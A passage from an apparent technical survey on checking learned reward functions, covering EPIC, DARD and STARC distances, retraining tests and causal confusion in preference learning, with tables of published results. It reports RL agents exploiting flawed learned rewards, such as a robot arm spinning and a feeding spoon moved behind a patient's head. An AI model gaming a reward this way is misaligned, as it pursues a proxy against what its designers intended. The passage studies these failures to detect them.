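Gleave and colleagues' own measure is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison distance, or EPIC. It has two steps.

The first step replaces each reward by a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently. The three averages are the average reward for leaving s', for leaving s, and overall. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, the reward for the transition falls by 1. The average reward for leaving s also falls by 1, and the formula subtracts it, so the change cancels. The potential of s' cancels in the same way.

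The second step is to draw transitions from a chosen *coverage distribution*, calculate the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards, and convert it to the Pearson distance √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 when ρ = 1, about 0.71 when ρ = 0, and 1 when ρ = −1. Multiplying either reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the distance.

The corridor example shows this cancellation. The calculation weights all four cells equally in the averages and assumes that every move out of cell 4 has a true reward of 0. In the version with the false goal, moving from cell 2 to cell 1 has a reward of 4.5. The average reward is −3.625 for leaving cell 1, 1.375 for leaving cell 2 and 0.0625 overall. The canonical reward for the move is therefore 4.5 + 0.9 × (−3.625) − 1.375 − 0.9 × 0.0625, or about −0.19. The canonical reward is 0.58 for the move into the real goal and −0.19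 for each of the other four moves. The true reward and the version shaped with V* have the same six canonical rewards, so the distance between any two of the three reward functions is 0.

Gleave and colleagues make the same point with heatmaps of a 3 × 3 grid. Two of the maps look quite different, but their distance is 0. Two others have a distance of 0.27, even though they have the same optimal policy when moves never slip. The nonzero distance is correct because on a slippery grid one of the rewards makes it worth taking a detour to avoid the risk of falling into a "cliff" with a reward of −4.

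A small EPIC distance also limits how much true return an agent loses if it is optimal for the learned reward. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is at least 1 and grows when the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that the optimal policies make. The bound is loose. With rewards of 1 or −1, γ = 0.9 and K = 1, it equals 160D, but the returns of two policies can never differ by more than 20, so the bound is informative only when D is below 0.125.

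Distances can still be useful for ranking rewards. Gleave and colleagues tested this in Fu and colleagues' maze with the moving wall. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, first on transitions from a random policy and then on a mixture of random and expert moves. The last two columns give the true return of new agents trained on each reward, averaged over nine seeds. Gleave and colleagues designed the "Mirage" reward to make EPIC fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than the reward at the goal.

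| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, mixed moves | New agent, same maze | New agent, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

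The mixed-move distances separate the rewards that work from those that don't. On random moves alone, Mirage looks better than any learned reward, because a random policy rarely reaches the spot where Mirage is wrong.

The result for state-only AIRL is surprising because in Fu and colleagues' own experiment, this kind of reward trained agents almost as well as the true reward did after the wall had moved. Here it failed even in the original maze, although the policy trained alongside it scored −5.4 there. Gleave and colleagues infer that the reward was reasonable on the transitions that policy made but poor on those an agent makes early in training. They also found AIRL slower and less stable than the other methods, so its success in this maze may depend heavily on the implementation.

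### Rewards for impossible moves

The averages in EPIC's canonical form pair every state with every other state. In the corridor, they include a jump from cell 1 to cell 3, which no agent can make. This does no harm when the reward is hand-written, but a learned reward network has never trained on such a jump and may output anything for it.

Suppose a network matches the true reward on every possible move but outputs 8 for that one jump. The typical reward for leaving cell 1 is then 2 too high. After canonicalisation, the move from cell 2 to cell 1 gets 1.16 and the move into the goal only 0.13, so the false goal reappears. The EPIC distance is 0.60, even though any agent would behave perfectly on this reward.

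Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called DARD to deal with this. It keeps EPIC's two steps but uses a model of the environment to average over states that can follow s and states that can follow s', rather than over arbitrary states. The last average still includes some impossible transitions, but they are nearly possible. In a long corridor, DARD never uses the reward for a jump of more than three cells.

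Wulfe and colleagues first checked this with a reward that matched the true one, apart from shaping, on possible transitions and was pure noise on impossible ones. In a task where an agent dodges bouncing balls, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64 and its DARD distance was 0. Agents trained on it did as well as agents trained on the noise-free version.

On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182). But the agent trained on the preference-learned reward scored 32.8, while the agent trained on the regression-learned one scored 82.3. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, with the regression-learned one closer (0.050 against 0.064). However, the size of the DARD distance was a poor guide to how well an agent would score. In the bouncing-balls task, a preference-learned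 reward was further from the true one, at 0.110, but its agent still earned 90% as much as agents trained on the best learned rewards.

DARD needs a good model of the environment, and the environment must not change much after the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works badly when neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as in a robot task with tiny time steps and a reward for closeness to the target. The differences that remain after averaging are then mostly noise.

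### What STARC guarantees

EPIC and DARD remove shaping but not S'-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes. So EPIC gives a positive distance between the two equivalent rewards in the earlier slippery-move example.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that remove both. One member starts from this canonical form, where π is any fixed policy, such as moving at random, and V^π(s) is the expected return from s under that policy:

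C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S') + γV^π(S')] − V^π(s)

This is the advantage of action a over following π. Shaping cancels, as it does in any advantage, and averaging over next states S' removes redistribution. The next steps are to divide the result by its overall size and measure the distance between the two rewards.

Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds that hold for every STARC distance in a given finite environment. Both concern the true return lost by choosing whichever of two policies the learned reward ranks higher, measured as a share of the gap in true return between the best and worst policies. This loss is at most a constant times the distance for every pair of policies, and at least another constant times the distance for some pair. The worst-case loss is therefore small if and only if the distance is small, and a distance of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies identically.

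EPIC has neither guarantee. Its bound limits the loss only relative to the size of the rewards, which can be very large even when the choice of policy makes little difference. For example, adding a potential of 5,000 in cell 1 of the corridor makes the rewards very large, but the best and worst policies from that cell still differ by only 0.81.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random 32-state environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance above. In large environments the distance has to be estimated from samples, which makes it much less accurate. On Reacher, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when it should have been 0. A reward with a second, weaker target scored 1.26, and the true reward with its sign reversed scored 1.71. The estimates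 still ranked the three rewards in the correct order, and Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise in the estimate, which always adds to the distance.

STARC is precise about one environment, which is a drawback when the environment may change. In the earlier example with states A and B, a reward for taking action a and a reward for being in A explain the expert equally well. Their STARC distance is 0 under the original dynamics, so it doesn't reveal the entanglement. EPIC detects the entanglement because it compares the rewards for taking a and arriving in B, which was impossible during training. To detect it with STARC, a researcher has to calculate the distance for the new dynamics. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) still describes policy invariance as crucial for comparing rewards. EPIC achieves this invariance by ignoring shaping, scale and shift.

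### Retraining from scratch

The policy that comes out of reward learning is not much evidence about the reward. The two developed together, and the policy may owe its skill to earlier versions of the reward that no longer exist. Retraining removes this help:

1. Freeze the learned reward.
2. Train a new, randomly initialised policy on it.
3. Score that policy by the true reward.
4. Repeat with other seeds and in altered surroundings, such as a maze with a moved wall.
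5. Train agents on the true reward in the same way, to see what the RL algorithm can achieve.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) used this test on rewards learned from preferences. During learning, a "sampler" policy produces behaviour, a program compares 50-step pieces of it using the true reward, and the reward network trains on those comparisons. On Half-Cheetah, they varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

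Training the samplers for longer improved their performance, but new agents then did worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled sampler produces almost only good behaviour, so the network has few examples of the transition from bad to good, where a new agent needs guidance. With 1 million steps, the comparisons covered the range of true rewards much more evenly.

A heatmap from their second experiment shows the fault directly. A 20 × 20 grid has an inside room and an outside room, joined by a two-cell gap, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The samplers mostly stayed inside and covered the outside room poorly. In the map from a single network, some outside cells are brighter than any inside cell. New agents trained on single networks behaved inconsistently, and many earned almost nothing. McKinney and colleagues then averaged five networks, each normalised separately.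 The false peaks shrank because they were in different places in different networks, and every new agent did at least as well as its sampler. They calculated the new agents' policies exactly instead of using RL, so the failures came from the rewards.

Retraining and distance measurements can lead to different conclusions about a learned reward. On a smaller 10 × 10 grid, the EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but new agents trained on the learned reward did no worse. The distance may have reflected errors that didn't affect the best route.

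### Accurate on test data, wrong for training

The usual check on a reward learned from preferences is whether it predicts comparisons held out from training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that passing this check can be weak evidence that the reward is right. They trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons in three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. They then trained new agents on the learned reward and on the true one, with three seeds each.

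| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success of agents trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Success of agents trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Learned reward earned by agents trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| Learned reward earned by agents trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |

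The last two rows show that RL was not at fault. It found behaviour that the learned reward really does rate above successful behaviour.

In the feeding task, the network had learned to reward a small signed distance between spoon and mouth. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where a smaller signed distance is also a smaller actual distance. The new agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head, where the signed distance is negative.

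The reaching arm folded up and spun. Tien and colleagues made a gradient map of the learned reward, with one row for each input, such as a joint speed or the distance to the target. The gradient for joint speed was only slightly positive, so its row is faint. But spinning raises the speed enormously, so multiplying the small gradient by the change in speed gives a large reward. A gradient map therefore needs a second plot showing how far each input can move, which Tien and colleagues provided. When they removed the inputs unrelated to the task, including the joint speeds, performance improved drastically.

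They also calculated EPIC distances for rewards trained on noisy preferences. These rewards were closer to the true reward than those trained on noise-free preferences on the data used for reward learning, but further from it on the states that the new agents visited. Choosing between the rewards by their distance on the training data would therefore have meant choosing the worse one.

Researchers still use tests of this kind. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a reward from recordings without using RL to train a policy. They evaluate it on control performance, such as the success rate in a point maze and the subtasks completed in a simulated kitchen, and on how well the reward distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones. They report that it matches or beats earlier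 methods and trains two to three times as fast in most settings.

These tests suit the method's purpose, but they can't show whether a map of its reward is readable. The method first learns how Q changes with the action, which leaves an unknown amount for each state that a separate stage estimates. As in IQ-Learn, an error in that estimate amounts to potential shaping, so both tests could miss it even if it put a false goal on the map. The trajectory test has another weakness, which Tien and colleagues found. A reward can sort the trajectories in a test set almost perfectly and still fail on those a new agent produces.

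### Which check catches which fault

The table sets the numerical checks beside the randomisation test and the altered inputs described earlier.

| Fault | Distance from true reward | Randomisation test | Altered inputs | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Yes, if plain correlation is low but EPIC distance is near 0 | No | Yes, if single steps and whole trajectories give different verdicts | No, the policy is still right |
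| Entangled actions | Yes with EPIC; with STARC only for the new dynamics | No | Yes, by giving an action a different outcome | Only in altered surroundings |
| Poor coverage | Only if the sample includes the missing states | No | Yes, if someone tries those states | Yes, if the new agent can reach them |
| Spurious pixels | Only on data where the cue and the goal separate | No | Yes, the most direct check | Only if the cue misleads the new agent |
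| Unfaithful saliency | No | Yes, though a pass proves little | Yes, if the predicted response fails to appear | No |

Retraining on a learned reward misses the most errors when the environment hasn't changed. In the TwoGoals gridworld, Michaud and colleagues trained good policies on a learned reward that encoded the wrong rule. In a simpler case from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The retrained agent correctly goes to A, so nobody notices the error until A becomes unreachable and the agent chooses C.

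### When there is no true reward

Outside a benchmark, the true reward isn't available, so nobody can fill in the first column of the table or use that reward to score a retrained agent. The randomisation test still works, and so does testing with altered inputs wherever a person can say what the reward should be. That is often easier for one unusual image than for the whole task.

Distances remain useful for comparing learned rewards with each other. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping rewards learned by different methods or from different data, arguing that a large group is more likely to be right. This inference is weak if the rewards in a group share data or assumptions, as the networks in the locked-room example did. A large distance between two rewards is more informative, because they can't both be close to the true reward.

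A researcher can also compare the learned reward with a proxy for the true one, fitted to people's careful judgements of a limited number of transitions. EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if the proxy is within 0.10 of the true reward, a learned reward that is 0.05 from the proxy is at most 0.15 from the true reward. Outside a benchmark, the researcher can only guess how far the proxy is from the true reward.

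A retrained agent can reveal a fault even without a true score. IRL assumes that the expert is nearly optimal, so the demonstrations should earn close to the highest possible learned reward. If a new agent earns 45 and the demonstrations earn 3, as in the reaching task, either the reward or the assumption is wrong. The scores alone don't show which one. Brown and colleagues' Breakout agent beat its best demonstration by playing better, while the robot arm did it by spinning, and somebody had to watch the recordings to tell the difference. Counting how often the new agent enters states missing from the training data also helps, since Tien and colleagues found that their failing agents had moved far from those data.

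All this requires letting an agent act on a reward that may be wrong, which Wulfe and colleagues point out is often unacceptable in driving or healthcare. In such settings a researcher can retrain only in a simulator, and the result is only as good as the simulator's model of the states that matter.
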